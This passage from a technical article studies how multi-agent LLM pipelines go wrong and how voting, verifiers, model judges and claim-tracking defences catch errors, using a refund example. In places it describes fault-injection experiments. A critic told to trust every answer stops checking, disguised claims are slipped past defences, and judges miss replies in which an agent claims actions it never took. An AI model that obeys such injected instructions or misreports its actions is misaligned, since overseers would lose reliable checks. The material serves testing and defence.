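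The errors were close to independent even though every vote came from the same model. In a preliminary test, two runs on the same 10,000 steps never failed on the same step. The agents had the strategy, so most errors were mistakes in carrying it out rather than a shared misunderstanding. Even so, one step needed 18 votes because the model repeatedly misread which disk was on top of a peg.

### Why many tasks don't fit

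The method works only if someone knows the steps in advance. The Towers of Hanoi has a simple published procedure, which every agent received in its prompt. A research task has no such list, because what an agent should search for next depends on what it has just found. Meyerson and colleagues also had agents split up multiplication problems and vote on how to split them. This worked for five-digit numbers, but multiplication still has clear steps and one correct answer.

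Voting also requires the correct answer to be the most likely one at every step. If agents get a step right 40% of the time and otherwise all give the same wrong answer, requiring a lead of four votes lowers the success rate for that step to 16%, and one such step can make a long run fail.

Finally, the system must tell when two answers match. Exact comparison works for moves in a puzzle, but two good letters to a customer will rarely share a sentence. Patel and colleagues group answers whose numerical representations of meaning are similar, so "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as one answer. The same method might also group "refund the customer $60" with "refund the customer $75", since they differ only in the amount. The refund pipeline should therefore have its agents vote on the order number and the amount as separate fields, and let one agent write the letter afterwards.

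### Comparing the reasoning instead of counting votes

When a majority is wrong, the correct answer may still be among the others. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, introduce AgentAuditor, which tries to recover it. It works in three stages:

1. It splits each agent's reasoning into short steps and merges similar steps into a tree, so that each disagreement becomes a fork.
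2. At each fork, a model called the auditor reads the steps that the agents share and the first few steps of each branch. It chooses a branch by checking facts, logic and the task's constraints.
3. It follows the chosen branches to a final answer. If it has kept several branches open and they lead to different answers, it compares those answers at the end.

Suppose five policy subagents agree that the kettle qualifies for a full refund, but three approve the list price of $75 and two approve the $60 the customer paid. The auditor only has to decide which price the policy refers to.

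Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on examples where counting supporters wasn't enough to identify the correct branch. Across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks, AgentAuditor scored an average of 3.2 points higher than majority voting. The next table separates cases where the majority was right from cases where only a minority was.

| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, minority right |
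|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| A model judges the full reasoning | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and AMC contains harder competition problems. AgentAuditor overturned some correct majority answers, including about one in twelve on AMC, so it helps overall only where wrong majorities are common enough.

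It used 973 tokens per problem, compared with 1,762 for a model that judged the full reasoning and 2,046 for one that solved the problem again. These tokens are in addition to those used to generate the original answers, whereas counting votes needs no further model calls.

The tests used small Llama and Qwen models, and AgentAuditor's advantage over voting shrank as the models improved. On GSM8K, the advantage was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. AgentAuditor also can't help when every agent follows the same wrong reasoning.

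### Debate

In a debate, agents read one another's answers and revise their own before the final vote. A correct agent can persuade the others, but so can a confident wrong one. Their final votes are also no longer independent. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, cite earlier studies in which debate did not consistently beat voting without discussion.

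Yang and colleagues' baseline results were similarly mixed. On GSM8K with the small Llama model, debate followed by a vote scored 75.8%, while voting on repeated answers from one model scored 54.2%. With a Qwen model of the same size, debate scored slightly lower, at 87.1% compared with 88.6%. Debate was also slightly worse on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Debate uses many more tokens than a plain vote. If five agents each write 500 tokens, a plain vote uses 2,500 output tokens. Two rounds of revision raise this to 7,500, and the agents also read 20,000 tokens of one another's answers. A pipeline should therefore start with a plain vote and add debate only if it performs better on the pipeline's own tasks with the same token budget.

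### When disagreement should stop the pipeline

Tieman and Markou describe a voting rule under which a panel of five answers only if at least t members agree, and otherwise abstains. The table shows the rule's effect for agents that each err 10% of the time, assuming that wrong agents all give the same answer. The correlated columns use the mixture formula with ρ = 0.3.

| Agents that must agree | Independent: wrong | Independent: no answer | Correlated: wrong | Correlated: no answer |
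|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0% | 3.6% | 0% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 3.0% | 29% |

Requiring four of five votes instead of three removes almost all the errors of independent agents. With correlated agents, it removes the scattered mistakes but not the shared ones. Requiring all five votes then leaves many more cases unanswered for almost no benefit.

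The right threshold depends on how the pipeline will use the answer. If the agents disagree about how to label a case, the pipeline can accept a 3–2 vote, because an employee can change the label later. If they disagree about a refund amount, the pipeline should reread the order, then stop and ask a person if the agents still disagree. The Six Sigma Agent instead forces a decision once it reaches its limit of thirteen agents. In one of Patel and colleagues' examples, it accepted a 9–4 vote on whether a contract limited a company's liability, although the split was a good reason to ask a lawyer.

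When two models agree on a false claim, asking them about its opposite sometimes reveals the error. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a claim and its opposite separately. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which statement is true. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers. It misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject its opposite.

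Voting won't catch every error the agents share, so even a unanimous vote shouldn't be enough to release a refund without a check against the order database.

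## Checking a subagent's output before it is used

A check compares an agent's output with something like a rule, a database or the result of running it, whereas a vote compares agents with one another. Verification problems made up nearly a quarter of the failures in MAST, and the most common of them was a check that gave the wrong result.

### Kinds of check

Suppose the policy subagent decides to refund $75, the kettle's list price, when the customer paid $60. The table orders six kinds of check from narrowest to broadest.

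| Check | What it does in the refund pipeline | Result for the $75 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Format check | Confirms that the amount is a positive number with two decimal places | Accepts it. This check would catch "sixty dollars". |
| Rule on values | Confirms that the amount is no higher than the list price | Accepts it. This check would catch $7,500. |
| Comparison with the source record | Reads the price paid from the order database | Rejects it, because $75 is not $60. |
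| Executable test | Makes the refund in a test copy of the payment system and checks the order's balance | Rejects it, because the shop would pay out more than it received. This check would also catch a second refund of $60. |
| Model judge | Reads the decision, the policy, the message and the order, and assesses whether they fit together | May reject it, if the judge sees the order and compares the amounts. |
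| Human review | An employee looks at the case | May reject it. The employee can also allow for things the policy doesn't cover, such as a promise made by phone. |

The first four are ordinary programs. They take little compute and give the same result every time, but they only find errors that a developer anticipated. A model judge or an employee can notice unexpected problems but may overlook obvious ones, so it makes sense to run the programs first and leave what remains to the judge and the employee.

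The verifier has to compare the decision with the original record. If the order subagent misreports the price paid as $75 and the verifier uses that report instead, the two figures match and the wrong refund goes through. The verifier also misses errors in any field it doesn't compare. If it checks only the price, a refund for the customer's toaster would match the toaster's price in the database, even though the complaint was about the kettle.

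### The arithmetic of an imperfect verifier

Suppose a subagent is right 80% of the time, and the verifier catches 70% of wrong outputs and rejects 5% of right ones. Out of 1,000 outputs:

- 800 are right. The verifier accepts 760 and rejects 40.
- 200 are wrong. The verifier rejects 140 and accepts 60.

The verifier accepts 820 outputs, and 60 of them, or 7.3%, are wrong. Without the check, 20% would be wrong.

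The pipeline can try again on the 180 tasks whose outputs the verifier rejected. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance that this produces a right answer. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a right output, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is both right and accepted with probability a = τp, and the verifier accepts it, right or wrong, with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). With up to N independent attempts,

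success = (a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, and a/s is the share of accepted outputs that are right. Only the first depends on N. In the example, a is 0.76 and s is 0.82, so the success rate rises from 76% with one attempt to 89.7% with two, but it cannot exceed 92.7%. However many attempts the pipeline makes, 7.3% of accepted outputs are wrong. With more attempts the pipeline gives up less often, so the number of wrong refunds rises from 60 per 1,000 with one attempt to 73 with unlimited attempts.

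*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed the practical effect on programming tasks, using short unit tests as the verifier and longer test suites to check whether the accepted programs were correct. Some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of the programs that passed the short tests were wrong. With a penalty for each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it was sometimes zero when the penalty exceeded the reward for a correct program.

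### Shared blind spots and repeated mistakes

The verifier may be worst at catching the mistakes that the subagent tends to make. Suppose half of the subagent's wrong decisions come from interpreting "full refund" as the list price, and the verifier interprets the policy the same way. It catches none of those mistakes and 70% of the others, so it accepts 130 of the 200 wrong outputs, and 14.6% of accepted outputs are wrong. If the verifier missed all of the subagent's mistakes, 20.8% of accepted outputs would be wrong. This is slightly worse than having no verifier, because it would still reject 40 correct outputs.

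Retries do further harm if the subagent fails on the same refunds every time. The table's columns for repeated errors assume that the subagent always gets the same 20% of refunds wrong and that the verifier judges each attempt independently.

| Attempts allowed | Independent errors: no answer | Independent errors: share of accepted outputs that are wrong | Repeated errors: no answer | Repeated errors: share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
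|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 7.3% | 18% | 7.3% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 7.3% | 10% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 6.9% | 14.1% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 7.3% | 0% | 20% |

With repeated errors, the second attempt adds 42 wrong refunds per 1,000 and only 38 right ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes the same effect in mathematical reasoning, where an answer that passes only after many failed attempts is more likely to be wrong. A program that rejects $75 every time avoids this problem, but a model judge may accept on the third reading an answer it rejected on the first. The pipeline should therefore keep a list of rejected answers and refuse them if a subagent submits them again.

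Adding judges doesn't necessarily help, because they often make the same mistakes. In public data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. A majority vote makes accepted answers less reliable if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Suppose the verifier in the example accepts 30% of wrong outputs because a third of them look convincing and any judge accepts those 90% of the time, but always rejects the rest. A majority of three such judges would accept 32.4% of wrong outputs, up from 30%, and 99.3% of right ones, up from 95%. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong would rise from 7.3% to 7.5%, with three times as many judge calls. Iyengar found that real judges met the condition for a majority vote to reduce reliability on the mathematics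 problems but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

### MAS-FIRE: faults in systems with and without a critic

The calculations so far treat the verifier separately from the rest of the pipeline. In MAS-FIRE, Jia and colleagues injected faults into whole systems to see which ones recovered. They used 15 types of fault:

| Category | Types of fault |
|---|---|
| Planning | A plan that no agent can carry out; missing critical information |
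| Memory | Lost conversation history; a context cut down too far |
| Reasoning | A plausible false statement |
| Action | The wrong tool; a wrong argument; a badly formatted argument |
| Configuration | Conflicting roles for one agent; an instruction to trust other agents blindly |
| Instruction | Contradictory requirements; vague requirements |
| Communication | Messages that return to their sender; duplicated messages; messages sent to unrelated agents |

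They injected these faults by changing prompts, rewriting agents' outputs and rerouting messages. Each of the three systems ran once with GPT-5 and once with DeepSeek-V3.

| System | How it works | Tasks | Solved without faults: GPT-5 | Solved without faults: DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Agents write software in a fixed sequence | 164 coding problems | 99.0% | 89.0% |
| Table-Critic | A judge checks each answer and sends errors back for correction | 400 questions about tables | 87.0% | 78.3% |
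| Camel | Two agents play a user and an assistant | 251 online shopping tasks | 37.8% | 33.0% |

Since the systems differ so much without faults, Jia and colleagues measure each one against its own baseline. The robustness score for a fault f is

RS(f) = tasks solved under fault f / tasks solved without faults

A pipeline that completes 80 refunds normally and 60 of them under a fault would score 75%.

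When the plan was impossible to carry out, MetaGPT scored 55.9% with GPT-5 and 43.8% with DeepSeek-V3, because one bad plan stopped every later step. Table-Critic stayed above 89% with both models, because its critic could detect the bad plan and repair it. The critic may not explain the whole difference, because the two systems worked on different tasks. Each system also attempted each task only once, so some of the failures may be due to ordinary variation between runs.

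Table-Critic was protected only as long as its judge kept checking answers. When the judge was told to trust every answer, GPT-5 obeyed, so the correction loop never started and the system scored only 6.3%. With DeepSeek-V3, which often questioned the answers anyway, it scored 70.6%. GPT-5, the stronger model, did worse only because it obeyed. It handled the false statements and impossible plans in MetaGPT better than DeepSeek-V3 did.

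A check that exists only as a sentence in a prompt can disappear when someone changes the prompt, whereas a program that compares a refund with the order database would keep working.

Jia and colleagues sort the ways in which systems tolerated faults into four tiers:

- **Mechanism:** the system's structure provides the protection, for example through retries or a loop that sends rejected work back. After faults in tool calls, these mechanisms started in at least 85% of tasks and always fixed the immediate error, but some of those tasks still failed later.
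- **Rule:** fixed code handles a known problem, such as duplicated messages. In MetaGPT, this code resolved every communication fault.
- **Prompt:** clear instructions keep agents in their roles. This tier is weak when the instructions themselves are wrong.
- **Reasoning:** the model notices a contradiction and works out what was meant. It is the main defence against plausible false statements and flawed requirements, which pass through the code because their format is correct.

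In the refund pipeline, the first tier includes returning a rejected decision to the policy subagent. The second includes a program that forbids refunds above the price paid, and the third includes telling the judge to check that price. The last tier covers a policy subagent that detects by itself that $75 doesn't match the customer's receipt.

### Building a compiler against tests and a reference

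Executable tests can support much longer work if they are good enough. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a C compiler without an orchestrator. Each agent chose its own next task and claimed it with a small file so that no other agent would take it. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000 in model costs. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor.

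Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the environment around the agents. He writes that the verifier must be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. He collected existing compiler test suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. When new features began to break old ones, he added automatic tests that every change had to pass. To save time, agents could run a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent kept its own sample from run to run so that it could recognise new failures, and different agents ran different samples.

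The Linux kernel was harder to test because it is one large task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler, as a reference:

1. The test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with the new compiler.
2. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its files correctly.
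3. If the kernel failed, the test program recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause.

Different agents could then work on bugs in different files.

The compiler passes 99% of most test suites, including a demanding one written for GCC. It still can't build every project, the programs it compiles run slower than GCC's even with GCC's optimisations turned off, and it relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors. Carlini warns that people can easily see tests pass and assume the job is done. According to Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner, an outside expert who created the widely used compiler tools LLVM and Clang, looked at the compiler's own code and was generally impressed. Few pipelines have a reference as good as GCC, so many developers use a model judge for whatever their programs can't test.

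### How accurate model judges are

Under good conditions, model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods with five models on 931 human-labeled runs of agents that operate phone apps. The judges were right in 76.4% to 90.9% of cases, while two human annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. A simple method that showed the judge 48 screenshots did about as well as more elaborate ones. Some models tended to reject successful runs and others to accept failed ones. When a judge decides whether a payment goes through, which of these errors it tends to make matters more than its overall accuracy.

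Specific criteria help a judge check a subagent's output. In a sample of 100 runs in *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge with a list of explicit requirements agreed with people on 95.7% of the requirements and 97.0% of whole tasks.

The information given to the judge can matter even more. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk that handles refunds, and created 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one inserted fault each. In 50 of the faulty runs, the desk refunded the wrong amount and the final reply to the customer did not reveal the error.

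| Check | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | Wrong refund amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed rules | 66.7% | 0% | Caught all 50 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, sees only the request and the reply | 61.3% | 33% | Could not tell them from correct refunds |
| Qwen2.5 14B, checks every step | 85.7% | 0% | Caught all 50 |
| Majority of three such step-by-step checks | 84.3% | 1% | Caught all 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, checks every step | 99.0% | 100% | Flagged all 50, along with every correct refund |

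The last row shows why a detection rate means little on its own. Mohammadi recommends reporting the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share it flags when the same runs have no fault. The Llama judge scores about zero on this measure because it flags runs about as often without the fault as with it.

Even the step-by-step judge often failed to check the final reply. In some runs, Mohammadi added an invented promise to the reply, such as a claim that the agent had also cancelled a subscription. The judge caught one wording in all eight runs but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. It also did worse on natural mistakes. When a model ran the support desk, the rules and an outcome check found 13 faulty runs, and a repeat of the step-by-step judge flagged only six of them.

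Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, reached similar results using six open models to judge agents that work with health records. She inserted 416 errors into copies of correct runs. Judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of correct runs and could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. When they also saw the agent's actions and the records it received, they flagged only 7% of correct runs. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve the judges overall, and it made them worse at noticing misreported values. The next table compares a rule-based checker with a majority vote of the six judges when they saw the full run.

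| Inserted error | Rules caught | Majority of judges caught |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required laboratory check | 100% | 95% |
| Claimed an action that it had not taken | 100% | 90% |
| Used the wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
| Used the wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Misreported a value from the record | 70% | 35% |
| All eight types | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the judges caught 97%, because they missed different errors. The judges were worst at catching misreported values, such as $75 when the record contains $60. Ghafouri read 40 verdicts in which judges called a run safe, and in nine of them the judge had pointed out that the value contradicted the record but accepted it anyway. Mohammadi's judge caught every wrong amount, but the replies in his runs still stated the correct amount, which gave the judge a second clue. In either case, a program should compare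 the numbers.

A pipeline can also fail to act on a problem that its judge detects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. In one batch of 100 test conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the automatic gate reported none. In a later set of 220 conversations, the model judge noted suspected bugs in 125. But its scoring form had no category for errors in the cart or the order confirmation, so it filed almost all of these notes under "brand voice". The gate also did not use the judge's scores, and blocked only crashes, missing replies and a few fixed conditions.

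Human reviewers also miss defects. When two people independently read 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine. They disagreed on eight conversations, and in seven of those, one of them had missed a real defect.

A shop can't rely on published accuracy figures for its own judge. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so a rate measured on one agent may not hold for another. The paper recommends having people audit a random sample. The shop should repeat the audit whenever it changes the policy subagent, even if the judge stays the same.

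### Cost, delay and false rejections

The time and money needed for checks vary greatly. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge took 10.4 seconds per run on one workstation. Taking the majority of three verdicts raised this to 30.2 seconds without a measurable benefit, while the fixed rules took almost no time. The simple judge in Wang, Gu and colleagues' study used 3,500 tokens per run with GPT-5-mini, while a more elaborate method used 21,900 and was no more accurate.

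False rejections are often the bigger problem, especially when errors are rare. If 1% of runs contained a fault, only 25% of the warnings from Ghafouri's best judge would be real, compared with 63% if 5% did. An employee who sees three false alarms for every real one may soon stop reading the warnings carefully.

Automatic retries after a false rejection can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector flagged 540 of a model's answers to 1,319 questions. Of these, 473 were wrong and 67 were right. Retrying fixed 58 of the wrong answers but made 50 of the right ones wrong, for a net gain of eight. At these rates, retrying increases the number of right answers only if more than about 86% of the flagged answers are wrong, and here 87.6% were. The model answered only about 28% of the questions correctly before retries, so a stronger model would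 probably fix more of its mistakes.

A shop can estimate whether a check is worth its cost. Let e be the share of decisions that are wrong, d the share of those that the check catches, and r the share of right decisions that it rejects. If a wrong refund loses L dollars, an employee's review of a rejected case costs H, and running the check costs c, the check saves money when

e × d × L > c + [e × d + (1 − e) × r] × H

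Suppose each wrong refund loses $15, each review costs $5 and always leads to the right decision, and the verifier catches 70% of wrong decisions and rejects 5% of right ones. If 20% of decisions are wrong, the verifier prevents $2.10 of losses per refund and adds $0.90 in review costs, so it is worth running if it costs less than $1.20 per refund. If only 1% are wrong, it prevents about $0.11 of losses and adds $0.28 in review costs, so it would lose money even if it were free to run. At that 1% error rate, a comparison with the order database that caught every wrong amount and rejected no right ones would still be worth up to $0.10 per refund.

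## How one wrong claim spreads between agents

When a false claim gets past a pipeline's checks, other agents read it. Suppose the order subagent reports the kettle's list price, $75, as the price paid. The policy subagent writes that the customer paid $75 and is owed $75, and the orchestrator notes that both subagents agree. A model judge that reads all three messages finds the figure three times, although every mention comes from one misreading. The agents in AI Village made a similar mistake when they took an empty file as proof that an invented contact list existed.

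### When repetition looks like confirmation

In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested whether models can tell independent sources from one source that others repeat. They gave 12 models sets of five web pages about invented facts. In 100 of the sets, every page ultimately relied on one weak source, such as an anonymous guess on a forum. Seven models presented the claim as established in 29% to 96% of these sets, while the other five did so in at most 5%.

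Two of those five, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were reacting mainly to the weak source's wording. When Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only which page cited which, just three of the 12 models were clearly affected by the citations. The table shows these three and two others.

| Model | Accepted the claim with one shared origin | Accepted the claim with two independent origins |
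|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| o3 | 12 of 100 | 71 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| GPT-4o | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Messages between agents often don't list their sources at all, so agents in a pipeline may have even less to go on.

A claim can also pick up new details as agents pass it along. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed unsupported claims through chains of five small open models. They told each agent to write a "concise verified summary" but gave it nothing to check the claim against. When the same model filled all five positions, the share of unsupported added details rose from 21% after the first agent to 31% after the last. In a chain of five different models, it rose from 6% to 59%, though the order of the models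 may explain part of that increase.

Errors don't always grow as they pass between agents. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran chains of two or three agents on topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Later agents corrected or weakened 54.6% of the claims tracked between agents and made only 7.3% worse. They also deleted or wrongly "corrected" 15.2%, and factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Models' training data covers these topics well but doesn't include what a customer paid for a kettle, so the refund pipeline can't be relied on to correct itself in the same way.

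### A contagion model

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe the spread of a single false claim much as epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease. An agent adopts the claim when it states it as true or relies on it, and mentioning the claim in order to reject it doesn't count. The model has four ingredients:

- **A**, the adjacency matrix, is a grid of zeros and ones. The entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's messages.
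- **sᵢ(t)** is the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t.
- **β**, the adoption probability, is the chance that reading one agent that holds the claim leads another to adopt it.
- **δ**, the correction rate, is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round.

From one round to the next,

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + [1 − sᵢ(t)] × [1 − Πⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))]

The first term covers an agent that already held the claim and didn't drop it. The second covers an agent that didn't hold it and adopts it now. The product Π is the chance that an agent isn't convinced by any of the agents it reads. If β = 0.4 and an agent reads two others that both hold the claim, it adopts the claim with probability 1 − 0.6² = 64%.

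While few agents hold the claim, the probabilities are small and the formula is close to a simple multiplication:

s(t + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t)

Here s(t) lists the probabilities for all agents, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves them unchanged. The claim then grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round, where ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of A in size. This factor is above 1, so the claim spreads, when

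βρ(A) > δ

The eigenvalue is easy to find for simple arrangements. In a two-way star of six agents, the orchestrator exchanges messages with five subagents that don't talk to one another. If the orchestrator has a weight of √5 and each subagent has a weight of 1, then in one round the orchestrator receives 5 and each subagent receives √5. Each agent receives √5 times its own weight, so ρ(A) = √5, or about 2.24. If all six agents read one another and each starts with a weight of 1, each receives 5, so ρ(A) = 5.

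Suppose β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3 for the agents in both networks. In the star, βρ(A) is 0.22, and the claim shrinks by about 8% per round. In the fully connected group, βρ(A) is 0.5, and the claim initially grows by 20% per round.

### Why the condition fails for a one-way chain

In a one-way chain, each agent reads only the previous agent's output. No message returns to an agent that has already passed it on, so ρ(A) = 0 and the condition is never met. But if six agents each hand their work over once, and each handoff passes on a wrong claim with probability β = 0.9, a claim from the first agent still reaches the last with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

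The condition detects only growth that feeds on itself through a loop. A chain has no loop, but a wrong claim that passes through it once can still make a refund pipeline pay the wrong amount. To estimate that risk, a developer should multiply the adoption probabilities along the path.

Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to data from groups of five agents, with 20 trials of five rounds for each arrangement. The values of ρ(A) in the table follow from the arrangements.

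| Arrangement | β | δ | ρ(A) | Share of agents holding the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with some random reverse links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0 to 1.73, depending on the links | 82% |
| Fully connected | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |

The chain reached 92% coverage even though its βρ(A) was zero. The fitted β also ranges from 0.37 to 0.92, so a value measured in one arrangement can't be used to predict the outcome in another. The fit is weak evidence for the model, since it adjusts two parameters to match four points on each curve. The "claim" was a random codeword that agents either repeated or didn't, so the test measures copying more than belief.

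A more realistic test placed an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of six agent frameworks, every agent adopted it, and in the sixth, LangChain, 89.2% did, even though the teams included reviewers.

### Starting points and peer pressure

The condition also doesn't account for where an error starts, since ρ(A) for a star is the same whichever agent makes the error. In a LangGraph star, an error that began with the supervisor reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached only 9.7% of them. In CrewAI, another framework, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. Checking the supervisor's output is therefore more useful than applying the same checks to one worker.

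Another weakness is the assumption that every exposure has the same, independent chance of success. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, told small models how many of their ten peers had accepted a weather forecast. Adoption followed an S-curve: the first few endorsements had little effect, then adoption rose steeply. A plausible forecast needed three expert peers, or about nine unreliable ones, to reach a 50% chance of adoption. If adoption follows such a curve, four wrong agents that agree may convince nearly everyone even when one alone convinces nobody, so a test with only one wrong agent could make a group look safer than it is.

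Agreement was also hard to undo. In simulated groups of 30 agents, Banerjee and Moghaddas gradually added agents that never gave up the claim until the whole group believed it. The group kept believing it after they removed those agents' influence. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw the same persistence with planted claims in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, where targeted corrections cut acceptance from 84.4% to 27.8%. The $75 figure is much easier to stop at the first handoff than after four agents have built on it.

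### Tracking where claims came from

Xie and colleagues built a defence that sits between the agents and leaves their arrangement unchanged. It handles each message in four steps:

1. It splits the message into single claims.
2. It compares each claim with those already confirmed, using a graph that records where every claim came from and what it depends on. It releases supported claims and marks contradicted ones for correction.
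3. If a claim is neither supported nor contradicted, the response depends on the setting. "Speed" passes it on with a warning, "balanced" looks it up only if it comes from an influential agent, and "strict" always looks it up.
4. If any claim is contradicted, it returns the message to its author with the evidence and asks for a rewrite. After a fixed number of attempts, it drops claims that are still contradicted.

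In the refund pipeline, the strict setting would check the claim "the customer paid $75" before it is passed to the policy subagent. This helps only if the check uses the order database.

The defence kept the false claim out of the finished work in at least 89% of runs, averaged over three frameworks. That average includes runs in which the researchers inserted the claim openly, and undefended agents usually ignored those claims anyway. The table therefore also gives the average for claims disguised as company policy or an urgent security fix.

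| Defence | Clean results, all runs | Clean results, disguised claims | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 2% | 7,365 | 41 |
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 6% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Speed | 89% | 86% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 90% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The defence is a large improvement over none, but even the speed setting uses about three times as many tokens and takes almost four times as long as an undefended run. These ratios are approximate because the token and time figures for the defended systems include only runs with a usable, clean result. The defence was also weaker in some cases than on average. With LangGraph, the speed setting kept out only 58% of the claims disguised as policy.

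Blocking messages was essential. When the researchers left detection on but removed the step that holds messages back, only 3.1% of results were clean, and the system used almost 35,000 tokens per run.

The defence worked mainly by slowing the spread. In a LangGraph star, the speed setting cut the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.07 and the share of agents holding the claim from 80% to 18%. But βρ(A) was still above δ, so according to the model, the claim would have kept spreading in a longer run.

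A cheaper option is to send a verdict on the source along with each claim. Jiao and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly flagged 97 of 100 weakly sourced claims when asked directly. When the next step received only GPT-4o's summary, 76 of the 100 answers still called the claim established. Adding GPT-4o's verdict as a separate field cut that to three. With correct verdicts from Claude Opus, four cheaper models accepted none of the weak claims and all of the well-supported ones. They followed wrong verdicts almost as consistently, accepting 159 of 164 claims with an incorrect verdict, so the agent that assigns the verdict needs the most careful testing.

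Cao and Dou also attached to each claim a record of its source, evidence and history, and of whether anything supported it. In chains that used a single model, unsupported additions stayed at about 2% through all five stages. This keeps a false claim from growing but doesn't remove it, since no agent checks it against anything new.

Pipelines can also limit the influence of unreliable agents. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, checked claims, lowered trust in unreliable agents, and isolated the worst ones. In a group of six agents, this reduced the estimated number of others that each wrong agent convinced from 1.08 to 0.81. The share of false claims fell from 11.8% to 7.2%.

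### More links bring more accuracy and more contagion

Removing links between agents would slow the spread of an error, but agents also use links to compare answers. Niu and colleagues model both effects. Each agent in their model takes a majority vote over its own answer and its neighbours' answers, so adding links makes it more accurate but also lets a wrong agent influence more neighbours.

In their example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, and the target is 90%. If errors are independent, an agent needs 17 answers to reach it, its own and 16 from neighbours. For contagion, Niu and colleagues assume that a wrong agent exposes each neighbour to its claim 0.12 times on average before it is corrected. If every agent has k links and an exposed agent adopts the claim with probability q, then

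new adopters per wrong agent = q × 0.12 × k

The claim tends to die out if this number is below 1. The number corresponds to βρ(A)/δ in the model by Xie and colleagues, because ρ(A) equals k when every agent has k two-way links.

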